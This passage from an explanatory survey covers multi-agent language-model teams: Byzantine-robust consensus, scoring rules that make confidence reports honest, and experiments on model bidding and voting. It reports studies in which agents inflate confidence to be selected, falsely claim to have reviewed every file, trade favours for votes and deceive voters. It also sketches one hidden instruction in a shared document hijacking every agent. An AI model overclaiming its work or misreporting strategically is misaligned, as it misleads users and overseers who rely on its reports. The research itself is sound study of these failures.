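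Trimming works best when honest answers lie close together, and written answers often don't. Xu and colleagues converted agents' explanations into vectors and measured how far each lay from the centre of the honest group. Their filter accepted anything within 0.65 radians, but a tenth of the honest explanations were more than 0.99 radians away. The filter accepted 90% of the attacks designed to evade it. A stricter output format reduced the spread of honest answers about twentyfold but left the attacks as far from the centre as before, so the filter could then separate the attacks from the honest answers.

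### Selfish members and coalitions

Selfish members may all cheat at once, so the BAR backup service of Aiyer and colleagues limits only the number of Byzantine members. It allows any number of selfish, or "rational", members, provided that following the protocol is in their interest. If a member skips a message it owes a partner, that partner sends it nothing more until it sends the message, so skipping messages to save effort isn't worthwhile.

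In 2006, Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev, Rica Gonen and Joseph Halpern proposed a definition that treats coalitions separately, instead of counting colluders as Byzantine. They call a set of strategies (k, t)-robust if it meets two conditions:

- No coalition of up to k members can gain by deviating, even if up to t others behave arbitrarily.
- Those t members can't make the rest worse off.

Suppose a set of strategies is (k, t)-robust when a trusted go-between collects everyone's reports and tells each member what to do. Abraham and colleagues proved that a team with more than 3k + 3t members can replace the go-between with private messages between its members and keep this robustness. With k = 0, this is the familiar minimum of 3f + 1 members. A team of ten can tolerate three deviating members in total, whether colluders or saboteurs.

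A self-organizing team could in principle use this result to run an auction without an auctioneer. But the messages only preserve robustness that the auction already has. The VCG auction has little, because a losing agent can use its bids to raise a partner's payment or cut the winners' profits.

### Do the proofs apply to language models?

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that the classical guarantees do not apply to networks of language-model agents because the agents' outputs vary, nobody can verify their reasoning, and the number of compromised agents is unknown and can change. Chu also credits Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, with a proof that such agents need new verification methods, but their paper contains no such proof. Jo and Park describe and test a system in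 which some agents score other agents' answers, and they assume that most agents in each group are honest.

None of Chu's objections refutes the theorem. Some question whether real teams meet its assumptions, and others concern problems that it doesn't address.

The theorem still holds when language models' outputs vary, because members can announce any value, including clock readings that differ from one computer to the next. Honest members must relay messages and count reports exactly. A language model may make mistakes in this, but ordinary software can do it, so the model only has to supply the bid or vote. Varying outputs cause more trouble for a common use of the theorem, in which several computers run the same calculation and a majority vote overrides the faulty ones. Lamport and colleagues note that this use assumes all working computers produce the same output from the same input,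 which honest language models often don't.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested how well models reach agreement on their own. Fifteen honest agents running Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, had to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50, and were prompted to move towards the bulk of the other proposals. In one set of trials, they agreed in 7 of 10 runs without liars, but in only 1 of 10 with two liars. By the classical bound, a suitable protocol could have tolerated seven liars. When software trimmed the proposals before the models saw them, the agents agreed in all 10 runs with two liars. Anand and Pappas conclude that the prompted models fell short of what the theory shows is possible, which doesn't contradict the theory.

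Trimming also worked with more liars than the bound allows, because these liars gave extreme values. Beyond the bound, for any protocol there is some strategy that can defeat it, but a particular group of liars may not use that strategy.

Software should also do the averaging. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured how eight models with up to 9 billion parameters revised their confidence in a claim after hearing a peer's opinion. Some revised estimates fell outside the range of the two opinions, and some moved away from the peer's. For four of the eight models, simulated populations based on these measurements became confident that false claims were true. This undermines theories in which a group reaches agreement by averaging. It would also affect the repeated trimming described above if models did the arithmetic. If each result could be off by up to δ, the gap between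 honest agents might stop shrinking at about 3δ, and if all the errors went the same way, the whole group would drift. The Byzantine generals theorem isn't affected, because it doesn't assume averaging.

*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, a 2025 paper on when such teams should stop deliberating, calls classical assumptions "fundamentally incompatible" with language models because agents revise their answers after reading one another's reasoning, so an agreement may not last. A classical protocol avoids this by locking each member's value before the exchange begins, but it gives the team no way to judge when its answers are good enough to lock.

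A more serious problem is that copies of one model can fail together. The theorem covers any f liars, even if they collude, but not the probability that there will be more. Suppose a team of ten can tolerate three liars, and an attacker has a 5% chance of hijacking each agent. If the agents fail independently, the attacker hijacks more than three in about one run in 1,000. If they all run the same model and read the same document, a hidden instruction may hijack all of them or none, in which case the guarantee fails in one run in 20. Mixing models helps only if the models fail on different inputs.

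The bound is also harder to meet if honest mistakes count as Byzantine behaviour, as they do in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026). If ten agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, more than three will be wrong on 35% of questions even with no attacker. This definition makes sense for a team that needs the right answer. If the team only needs to agree on what each member said, an agent that is mistaken but relays messages faithfully does no harm.

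*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports the opposite result, that language models do better than the bound. On a set of school maths problems, teams of seven withstood up to six malicious members, although the bound allows only two. But with six malicious members, the one honest agent left has no other honest agent to disagree with. An honest agent can also solve a maths problem itself and reject wrong answers, whereas it cannot calculate a teammate's private bid.

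Pease and colleagues require an upper limit on the number of liars, but members needn't know the exact number or who the liars are, so Chu's point about the unknown number of compromised agents is only partly right. Anand and Pappas set their filter for six liars in runs that had none, two or four, and the agents agreed every time. The four-member protocol also works without detecting anyone, which answers Chu's other concern that agents may turn bad too gradually for classical methods to detect.

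Any upper limit on the number of lying members is hard to justify, because a malicious instruction can spread from agent to agent while the protocol is running, and in an open team a single party can keep joining under new names. A company that runs all the agents itself and controls what they read can justify a limit better than a marketplace that doesn't know who is behind each agent.

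## Experiments in which language models bid or report confidence

Bids may be false even when honest agents agree on what everyone bid. Researchers have tested how language models respond to rewards and how well they can predict their own performance, both of which affect whether they bid truthfully.

### A reward for selection

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* describes a team of six agents that search the web. Two run on Qwen3-8B, two on the smaller Qwen3-4B and two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent finds documents for a query and states the probability that they are relevant. Only the two agents with the highest stated confidence pass on documents, up to three each.

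To isolate the effect of a reward, the researchers fixed every agent's documents, evidence and initial confidence on 200 queries. They then asked each model for its final confidence under three descriptions of what it could gain. The models had no tool for calculating payoffs.

| Payoff described to the agent | Average change in confidence | Agents below the cutoff that moved above it |
|---|---|---|
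| None (the model simply reports again) | 0 | 0% |
| A benefit from selection | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| A benefit from selection and a score for accuracy | +0.070 | 51.6% |

The changes are relative to the first row because asking again alone moved the reports by 0.185 on average from their initial values. The cutoff is the confidence an agent needed to make the top two. When almost every agent that was below the cutoff reports a figure above it, the ranking is of little use for identifying which agents have relevant documents.

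### Why an accuracy score isn't enough

The accuracy score in the experiment was the Brier score, a strictly proper scoring rule:

S = 1 − (r − y)²

Here r is the reported probability, and y is 1 if the documents turn out to be relevant and 0 if they don't. For an agent that believes the probability is q, the expected penalty is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

The agent can't change the first term on the right. The second is zero for an honest report and d² for a report that is too high by d. If the score has weight η and selection is worth b, an agent gains by inflating its report past the cutoff whenever

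b > ηd²

Suppose an agent believes its chance is 0.60, and the rival in second place has reported 0.65. The agent can take second place by reporting 0.66. If η is 1, the penalty is 0.06² = 0.0036, so the agent gains by lying even if selection is worth only 0.1. Preventing this lie would require an η of about 28. If the agent needed to add only 0.01, η would have to be 1,000. No fixed weight is enough in every case, because the penalty shrinks with the square of the lie while the benefit of selection stays the same.

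In the web-search experiments, b and η were both 1. An agent that knew the cutoff could therefore gain by exaggerating enough to pass it, however large the exaggeration. The accuracy score should not have deterred a payoff-maximizing agent, yet it reduced average inflation by two-thirds.

### Removing the benefit

The simplest remedy is to charge each selected agent exactly what selection is worth to it and then pay it only for accuracy. The agent no longer cares whether it makes the top two, so an honest report is its best choice. The researchers credit this method, compensated proper scoring, to a 2011 paper by the computer scientist Craig Boutilier. Their own rule, the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism, adds a charge like the one in VCG:

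payment = −G − P + (z/ε) × (x × y + η × S)

- G is the benefit of selection, which the platform takes back.
- P is the pivot charge, the amount of reported value that the other agents lose because this one takes part.
- z is 1 if the platform audits the agent's documents and 0 if it doesn't. The platform audits at random with probability ε, whether or not the agent made the top two, and divides by ε so that the average payment stays the same.
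- x is the value of the agent's place, so the agent earns x if its documents are relevant and nothing if they aren't.
- S is the accuracy score, with weight η.

In the experiments, second place was worth 0.63. The agent that reports 0.66 instead of 0.60 can expect to earn 0.63 × 0.60 = 0.378 from its documents, but it pays a pivot charge of 0.63 × 0.65 = 0.410 for displacing its rival and still loses 0.0036 on accuracy. Overall, it loses about 0.035 by misreporting, nearly ten times as much as under simple compensation.

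Under either rule, reporting honestly is an agent's best strategy if agents calculate perfectly and the platform knows exactly what selection is worth. The pivot charge helps when agents make small mistakes, because it increases the cost of a report that changes who is selected. In the web-search task, it raised the average cost of such a report from 0.335 to 0.646.

The researchers did not test either remedy on unaided models. In one test, they gave the models a tool that listed the expected payoff of every permitted report but didn't mark the best one. With this tool, 2.1% of agents crossed the cutoff under simple compensation and 0.8% under the audited rule. Simple compensation led to exactly the selection that honest reports would have produced on 92.5% of queries, compared with 85.5% under the audited rule. The models could evidently read a table of payoffs and usually chose a good entry.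 When the platform paid for accuracy without removing the benefit of selection, the tool raised the share of agents that crossed the cutoff from 51.6% to 75.3%.

In other tests, a program chose the report with the highest expected payoff for each agent. The results show what would happen if agents maximized their payoffs and are not evidence of how models behave. Honest reports would have given a search quality of 0.453 on a scale from 0 to 1. Quality fell to 0.274 when payoffs depended only on being selected, and rose to 0.328 with the accuracy score and 0.452 with the audited rule. In a second task, six specialists diagnosed database faults and the team followed up two of their diagnoses. The success rate was 62.7% with the accuracy score alone and 90.7% with the audited rule.

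Better calibration doesn't remove the incentive to lie. DeepSeek's initial confidence was much more accurate than that of the Qwen models, but the reports calculated for its agents were the furthest from what they believed, by an average of 0.668 compared with about 0.2 for Qwen. The researchers caution that this doesn't mean DeepSeek is more strategic, because the result also depends on how far an agent's honest report is from the cutoff. An accurate agent with overconfident teammates may need to tell a large lie to compete.

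When the platform audited each agent with a probability of 10%, the variance of payments was 15 times as high as with full auditing in the search task and 30 times as high in the database task. More than half the rounds had no audit. Honesty would still pay on average, but an agent with little money could run out before its payments averaged out.

The platform also has to know what selection is worth to an agent. When the researchers added a 5% error to the platform's estimate, the calculated reports led to the honest selection on 46.5% of queries under the audited rule and about 15% under simple compensation, down from 100% for both. They also proved that any benefit the platform fails to take back, however small, can make lying profitable for an agent close enough to the cutoff. A company that runs all its own agents may be able to set this benefit itself. In a team with several owners,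 selection might bring an owner new customers or useful data, and the platform would have no way to measure their value.

### Predicting success and cost

A payment rule can at best make an agent report what it believes. *MarketBench* tests whether those beliefs are accurate. Each model received a description of a software problem and the commands for testing a solution. It then estimated its chance of solving the problem in one attempt and the number of tokens it would use. The prompt offered no reward for high or low estimates.

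| Model | Average stated chance | Tasks solved | Tokens forecast | Tokens used | Simulated auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% |
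| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% |

The models' success rates were within about five percentage points of one another, but their average forecasts differed by more than thirty. Only the two Claude models' forecasts were more accurate than predicting the model's average success rate for every task. All six models underestimated their token use, Gemini by a factor of about 31. The set-up may explain part of this error, because the models forecast from a short prompt but made the real attempts in a system that let them run tests and revise their work over many turns. An estimate based on writing a single answer would be too low.

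The last column comes from a simulation in which a program turned each forecast into a bid. It calculated the payment at which the agent would expect to break even if it had to pay $2 for a failure:

bid = (token cost + 2 × (1 − p)) / p

where p is the stated chance of success. The agent won the task if its bid was below a price limit drawn at random between $0 and $1. Even if tokens cost nothing, an agent can only bid less than $1 if it states a chance above two-thirds. GPT-5.2's average was 63.2%, so it rarely won. Gemini won almost 16 times as often, although both models solved 80.6% of the tasks.

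No model had a reason to lie in this test, and the program calculated the bids by a rule that suits an honest bidder. The auction still favored Gemini, the most overconfident model, and nearly excluded an equally successful one. In a real team, this could easily look like manipulation by Gemini.

The researchers then added each model's record on the other tasks to its prompt, including its success rate, average stated confidence and usual error in forecasting tokens. The average gap between stated and actual success rates, measured across groups of similar forecasts, fell from 0.107 to 0.062, but the auction's results barely changed. Agents earned an average of 24 cents less per task without the record, and 23 cents less with it, than they would have with perfect forecasts of which tasks they could solve. A record showing that a model succeeds 80% of the time can correct the model's general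 level of confidence, but it doesn't identify which tasks the model will fail.

An auction could not have improved results much here. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 37 by itself, and choosing the best model for each task would have raised that to 42.

### Claims of finished work

Paying agents by results could penalize them for their own bad forecasts, but the team has to find out what the results are. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents report their own work accurately. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, contains five file-review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. Each set of files was small enough for every model to read in full. The prompts asked the agents to explain the scope of their review and did not pressure or encourage them to lie.

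Software worked out from the log of each run which files the agent had opened. The standard was lenient. A file counted as read if the agent had seen a single line that appeared nowhere else. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. A language model then classified what the agents said about these 774 incomplete reviews:

- In 52.8%, the agent falsely claimed to have read everything.
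- In 27.5%, it didn't mention the gap.
- In the remaining 19.6%, it admitted that the review was incomplete.

All twelve models misled the user in most of their incomplete reviews, but in different ways. Only 9.8% of Grok-4.6's incomplete reviews contained an explicit false claim, but 65.9% didn't mention that the review was incomplete. Claude Opus 5's always described the scope of the review, falsely in 59% and truthfully in the rest. GPT-5.6-luna misled the user most often, in 96% of its incomplete reviews.

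Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The researchers don't try to establish whether the models intended to deceive anyone. Each agent's context included a record of the files it had opened, so it had the information to report accurately, but it may not have noticed the contradiction.

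A buyer relying on these final reports would have had no warning that 622 reviews, more than half of all runs, were incomplete. Under the rule from Porter and colleagues, the agents would have collected the reward for success instead of paying the fine.

Dividing the work among several agents didn't solve the problem. In a further 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or prohibited the use of subagents, to which the main agent delegates parts of the job. Teams that had to use subagents covered more of the files, but most of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. The main agent may repeat what a subagent told it. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without checking them.

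### Bidding when honesty is the best policy

Language models have bid in experimental auctions since at least 2023, when Jiangjie Chen and colleagues built AucArena, a simulated auction house for testing how models plan and carry out their bids. Many later experiments use the second-price auction because its best bid is known. The agents in these experiments are buyers, and each buyer's best bid is its true value for the item, so any other bid is an error.

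In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, three agents with private values of 40, 65 and 90 competed for one item. When all of them ran on Llama 4 Scout, the agent with the highest value bid exactly 90 in each of 30 auctions. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it did so only once in 30, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. That agent still won every auction, because any bid above 65 was enough. Checking only who won would not have revealed the false bids, but the same errors could change the winner if the next-highest value were 85.

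Parsing errors can also distort measurements of honesty. Llama 4 Scout seemed less truthful in the first version of this experiment because the researchers' program read the first number in each answer instead of the last, and the model had been mentioning other numbers before its bid.

*Engineering Simplicity* compares sealed bids with a rising-price auction, the selling equivalent of the falling-price auction for tasks. It tested four older models with values from $0 to $49. The table shows the average difference between their bids and their true values, which is negative when bids were too low.

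| Model | Sealed bid | Rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

All four models came closer to honest bidding when the price rose step by step. They may have done worse with sealed bids because their most common written plan was to bid slightly below the true value to leave room for a profit. That is sensible when the winner pays its own bid, but it gains nothing when the winner pays the second-highest. GPT-4o bid between 82% and 88% of its value on average whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. Its low bids seem to come from using a strategy suited to the first of these auctions in all three, although they look like strategic misreports.

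Clearer instructions reduced bidding errors in sealed auctions. The average error, in either direction, fell from $3.20 to $1.29 when the prompt explained what happens if a bidder wins or loses, and to $1.95 when it explained that a bid determines whether the agent wins but not what it pays. None of the 600 plans written after the second explanation repeated this principle, so a model may bid better without being able to explain why. Both improvements fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for all twenty prompts tested. Prompts that told agents to think about their opponents' bids increased the errors, which is a bad sign for teams that encourage agents to reason about one another.

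Language models and people make different bidding mistakes. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with human results reconstructed from published experiments. In second-price auctions, 67% of human bids were above the bidder's value and 6% were below. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash usually bid too low, and only Claude 3.5 Haiku bid too high more often than too low. A designer therefore can't use experiments with people to predict the direction of a model's errors. These three models did resemble people in which auctions were harder for them. For example, GPT-4o and the human bidders both did better with a rising price than with sealed bids. When bidders knew their own values, however, the small Llama 3 8B reversed the human order of difficulty, and GPT-5-mini made too few errors to compare.

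GPT-4o also adapted the timing of its bids to the rules. In a simulation of eBay, the winner made its decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions with a fixed end, but in only 2 of 30 when late bids extended the auction. Waiting until the end gives rivals no chance to respond, so a team that sets a fixed deadline may receive its bids all at once.

### More capable bidders

Newer models make far fewer errors in simple auctions. In the second-price auction, GPT-5-mini's bids differed from its true values by only about 0.2% on average. In the first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, a bidder with two rivals does best to bid two-thirds of its value if the others do the same. GPT-5-mini came within about 0.1% of this, so it understated its value by about a third. Both results match what theory predicts for a profit-maximizing bidder. Strategy-proof rules are therefore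 more reliable with better models, which are also more effective at exploiting other rules.

GPT-5-mini did not complete the rising-price auction in any run. It stated the best strategy at the start instead of answering step by step, so Shah and colleagues recorded no bids. A format that makes the right choice easier for weaker models may need changes to work with stronger ones.

GPT-5-mini also did worse when bidders didn't know what the item was worth. The item had the same value for everyone, but each bidder saw only a rough estimate of it. In such auctions, the bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win and pay too much, which economists call the winner's curse. GPT-5-mini's results differed from the theoretical benchmark by 30% under the first-price rule and 15% under the second-price rule, compared with 48% and 18% for humans. Many auctions for work are similar, since a bug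 may be equally hard for every agent but nobody knows how hard until someone tries to fix it. The agent that most underestimates the work would then bid lowest and win.

Capable models can also misunderstand the rules. *Engineering Simplicity* includes tests of GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose average error in the ordinary second-price auction was only $0.03. The researchers then reworded the description of the same auction, telling each agent that the other bids set its "price to win". Claude Sonnet 5, which had bid exactly its value before, was now off by $8.70 on average. In many of its plans, it had carefully worked out the best bid for a first-price auction instead. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while the two GPT-5 models were unaffected. A team that rewords its auction rules should therefore test its agents again.

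### Rankings instead of prices

A team can also assign tasks without prices by asking agents to rank the tasks. In deferred acceptance, each agent applies for its first choice, and each task goes provisionally to the applicant with the highest priority. Rejected agents apply for their next choice, and the process repeats until nobody is rejected. An agent can't gain by misreporting its ranking. A variant, efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, gives agents better results on the whole, but an agent can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking.

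*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* tests these and other methods in simulated markets with five applicants and five places, such as job seekers and companies. Every agent knew everyone else's preferences, which made profitable lies as easy as possible to find. Under both forms of deferred acceptance, the models reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people do. In an earlier experiment, 45 to 55% of people were truthful under the ordinary form and 65 to 70% under the adjusted form, although only the ordinary form is strategy-proof.

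The models' honesty didn't consistently follow the incentives either. Top trading cycles, another strategy-proof method, lets applicants in effect exchange their priorities. It did not always produce more truthful rankings than the adjusted form of deferred acceptance. In auctions, by contrast, GPT-5-mini's bids followed the incentives almost exactly. A high rate of truthful rankings doesn't show that the models understood the incentives, since they may just have copied the preferences in their prompts.

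Some false rankings are simple mistakes. Under ordinary deferred acceptance, the four older models in *Engineering Simplicity* ranked 4.2% of option pairs in the wrong order on average. After the researchers explained that a rejection only sends an applicant on to its next choice, the figure fell to 0.2%.

### The effect of stating a payoff

In several of these experiments, the prompt gave the models their objective. Shah and colleagues instructed every bidder that its top priority was to maximize expected profit. An agent that shades its bid given this prompt is following instructions, so its behavior doesn't show what it would do if it had only been asked to help the team.

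The same doubt affects the inflated reports in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*. Because the researchers held the documents and evidence fixed, the description of the payoff must have caused the increase. But the models may have exaggerated to get the benefit, or they may have taken the description as a hint that the user wanted high numbers. The second explanation better fits the effect of adding an accuracy score. Exaggeration was still profitable for an agent that knew the cutoff, yet the models became much more accurate, perhaps because the score sounded like a request for accuracy. More of them exaggerated when they could see the payoffs in a table. The same pattern would appear if the models were poor at working out the payoffs without the table, which may also have been the case.

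Models can also follow a prompted attitude to risk when the auction's rules make it irrelevant. In a second-price auction, even a cautious bidder should bid its full value, since it never pays more than that. Yet when *Engineering Simplicity* prompted the older models to be risk-averse, their average error rose from $3.20 to $4.71. Claude 3.5 Haiku overbid by an average of $8.40 when prompted to seek risk.

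These doubts matter less for teams with several owners. A company may well tell its agent to win profitable work, and the agent's bids will then be just as false whether it wants the profit or is only following orders. The 0.218 increase in stated confidence is probably an overestimate for a cooperative team whose prompts mention no individual payoff. Such a team could still receive false information, since agents misjudged their abilities in *MarketBench* and misreported their work in OverclaimBench without any stated reward.

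Training could also teach a model to exaggerate its confidence even when its prompt mentions no reward. None of these experiments tested this by training a language model to get selected and then asking for its confidence with a neutral prompt.

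## Experiments in which language models vote

Researchers can compare a bid with the agent's known value, but a ballot is harder to interpret. An agent may vote for its own answer to win, or because it rates that answer as correct. A vote is strategic if it depends on what the agent stands to gain, and biased if it depends on something irrelevant, such as the colour of a label. An agent that copies earlier votes is herding. All three can produce the same ballot, so researchers have to change one condition at a time to tell them apart.

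### Voting on each other's answers

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 answer questions as a team. An agent could propose an answer or vote for an existing one, including its own. Any new answer restarted the vote. The agent whose answer won then wrote the final version, with access to the other answers and the voters' comments.

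On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the team got 87.4% right. Gemini, the best single model, got 85.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. At least one agent had the right answer on 95.5% of the questions, so the team sometimes voted down a correct answer. On a question about how many of six stars an instrument could detect, only Claude was right, but the team chose a wrong answer that came with a more detailed analysis.

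By default, agents saw neither the authors' names nor the votes already cast. Tian and colleagues then revealed one or the other.

| Measure | Both hidden | Names shown | Votes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's votes that went to its own answer | 81.0% | 88.4% | – |
| Questions on which GPT-5's answer won | 29.8% | 40.9% | – |
| Questions that ended in a tie | 14.1% | 23.2% | – |
| Questions on which the first answer to receive a vote won | 54.1% | – | 67.8% |

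GPT-5 voted for its own answer four times out of five even when names were hidden. This is weak evidence of strategic voting, because no agent received a reward for winning, and an agent will usually judge the answer it has just worked out to be correct. GPT-5 voted for itself more often when names were shown, and that increase looks more like bias. Names can help voters judge which answers are likely to be right, since Claude got only 68.2% of the questions right by itself. But Grok and Gemini were both slightly more accurate than GPT-5, and Grok's answers also won less often once voters could see who wrote them.

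Self-voting also made it harder for the team to decide. When names were shown, 43 of the 46 ties involved at least two agents that had voted for themselves, compared with 22 such ties when names were hidden.

Showing agents the votes led to herding. When GPT-5's answer received the first vote, it won 80% of the time, up from 40%. Some agents wrote in their logs that they were choosing an answer because it already had a majority. Agents could also read the earlier voters' reasons, so good arguments may account for part of the effect. A manipulator could exploit herding without casting a false ballot, by answering quickly and voting for itself before anyone else votes.

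### Blocs that form around labels

Model names such as GPT-5 carry reputations, which makes bias hard to separate from a reasonable guess about quality. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, avoided this problem by giving agents false or meaningless labels. Groups of 9 to 25 agents, drawn from three to five families of open-weight models, had to elect a leader. In each round, every agent cast a ballot and sent a message to two others. The group succeeded if one candidate received at least 75% of the votes within 20 rounds, and no agent gained anything from which candidate won.

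The researchers looked for blocs of agents that tended to adopt one another's votes, and measured how well these blocs matched the agents' model families. On their scale, 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Groups without family labels scored between 0.02 and 0.08, but scores rose to between 0.24 and 0.53 when agents could see one another's families. When the researchers shuffled the labels so that every agent had a false one, the blocs followed the false labels. Blocs also formed when the labels were colours such as teal and coral.

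This is bias, since the labels told voters nothing about who would make a good leader and no agent gained from voting in a bloc. Hiding the labels removed the blocs. Groups with true family labels took about 1.4 times as many rounds to elect a leader as unlabelled groups and generated about 1.8 times as many tokens. Their success rate was 4% lower with 9 agents and about 15% lower with 12 or 25. In another version, the elected leader's answer to a science question counted as the group's answer, and labelled groups answered correctly about a tenth less often.

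The shuffled labels in Del Giudice and colleagues' study show that a label can attract votes even when it is false. In a team where agents describe themselves, a manipulator could therefore gain support by claiming to belong to the largest family, although the study did not include an agent that lied about its family.

### Elections for a paid post

Strategic behavior is easier to detect when agents benefit from winning the vote. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play a game with an elected manager. In every round, each agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60% and the agents share it equally, so an agent gets back 0.32 of each token it contributes. The manager can reward or punish individual agents. Every five rounds, the candidates make speeches and send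 private messages, then everyone votes, and the candidate with the most votes becomes manager. The prompts tell all agents to maximize their own earnings.

Incumbents were hard to remove. Voters replaced them in 4 of 48 elections in mixed-model groups and in none of 27 in single-model groups. Seyedin and colleagues attribute this to challengers splitting the opposing vote. For instance, an incumbent that votes for itself and has one other supporter beats three challengers with one vote each.

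They interpret the low turnover as a failure of accountability, but voters may have had little reason to want a change. In the main set of mixed groups, agents contributed something at least 99% of the time, and about 15 to 20 of their 20 tokens on average. In a single-model group, any new manager would have been another copy of the same model. The manager changed in only four cases, each time from Grok to Claude or the reverse, and both were among the more effective managers. The elections therefore don't show whether the agents would have removed a bad manager.

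The salary experiment gives clearer evidence of strategy. Seyedin and colleagues counted how often agents privately offered favours in exchange for votes, first when the manager was unpaid and then when the manager earned 5 tokens per round.

| Model | Offers per 100 agent-rounds, unpaid | Offers per 100 agent-rounds, paid |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
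| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Agents made fewer offers when the manager had to pay 3 tokens a round for the post. Since they made more offers when the post was worth more, the offers were probably strategic, although the agents were also following their prompts. Each setting had only five trials, and nobody checked the automatic classification of messages against human judgment, so small differences such as Claude's may mean little.

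The deals were also unreliable. Both sides kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace to the end, while voters broke 39% and managers broke 33%. A team can't prevent such trades by choosing a strategy-proof voting rule, because the proofs assume that an agent cares only about the result of the vote, not a private reward for its ballot.

### Elected leaders and group welfare

Elections can also make a group better off. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), groups of eight agents harvest a shared resource, such as fish in a lake, for up to six cycles. Each agent privately decides how much to take. The remaining stock then grows by a random factor between one and three, up to a limit, and the game ends early if too little is left. In groups with elections, four candidates each propose a harvesting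 policy every cycle, and the other agents vote. The candidates' prompts give them characters ranging from altruistic to competitive.

Across simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total than groups without leaders, and their resource lasted 128.6% longer. They also harvested 16.7% more than groups with a fixed leader. Voters usually chose candidates who wanted to protect the resource, and competitive candidates often received no votes. The voters seem to have voted sincerely, based on the merits of the policies.

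Some of the gain may come from the candidates' prompts rather than the vote. Groups without leaders contained only neutral agents, while groups with elections also contained candidates whose prompts made them take less. With GPT-4o and prompts that encouraged honesty, altruistic and prosocial candidates took less than 5 units per cycle on average, although each agent could have taken 6.25 sustainably.

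In the same GPT-4o simulations, groups with a fixed prosocial leader harvested 221 units on average, compared with 179 for groups that held elections and 101 for groups with a fixed competitive leader. Elections are therefore most useful when a group doesn't know in advance which leader it can trust.

That benefit depends on what candidates tell the voters. When three of the four candidates were individualistic or competitive, GPT-4o groups harvested 171 units under prompts that encouraged honesty and 122 under prompts that permitted deception, hardly more than the 118 harvested by groups without leaders. Every agent was allowed to deceive, so lies told during group discussions may have contributed to the drop as well as candidates' lies. Gemini's voters were also more willing to elect individualistic candidates under some conditions, particularly when agents could lie.

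### False ballots

None of these experiments tests whether a model will misreport its preferences because it has found a weakness in the voting rule. The benchmark by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues could test this. They plan to run each election with four different prompts, asking the model for a sincere vote, telling it to get the best winner it can, reminding it that honest voting matters, or giving it the role of an expert in voting theory. A model that casts false ballots only when told to get the best winner is following instructions, so it would be more worrying if a model cast them after a reminder about honesty. The benchmark also records which false ballots work, so it could show whether a model that rarely gains from lying is voting honestly or choosing false ballots that don't work.

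The closest evidence comes from rankings used to match applicants with places. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* includes tests of the Boston mechanism, which fills places permanently with the applicants that rank them first. An agent can lose a safe place by honestly ranking a more popular one above it. Agents that misreported their rankings got places they liked better. False rankings often left agents worse off under a more complicated rule, efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance. Models can evidently exploit a simple rule when they have full information, as they did in these tests, but voters rarely know how everyone else will vote.

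### The ETH Zurich consensus game

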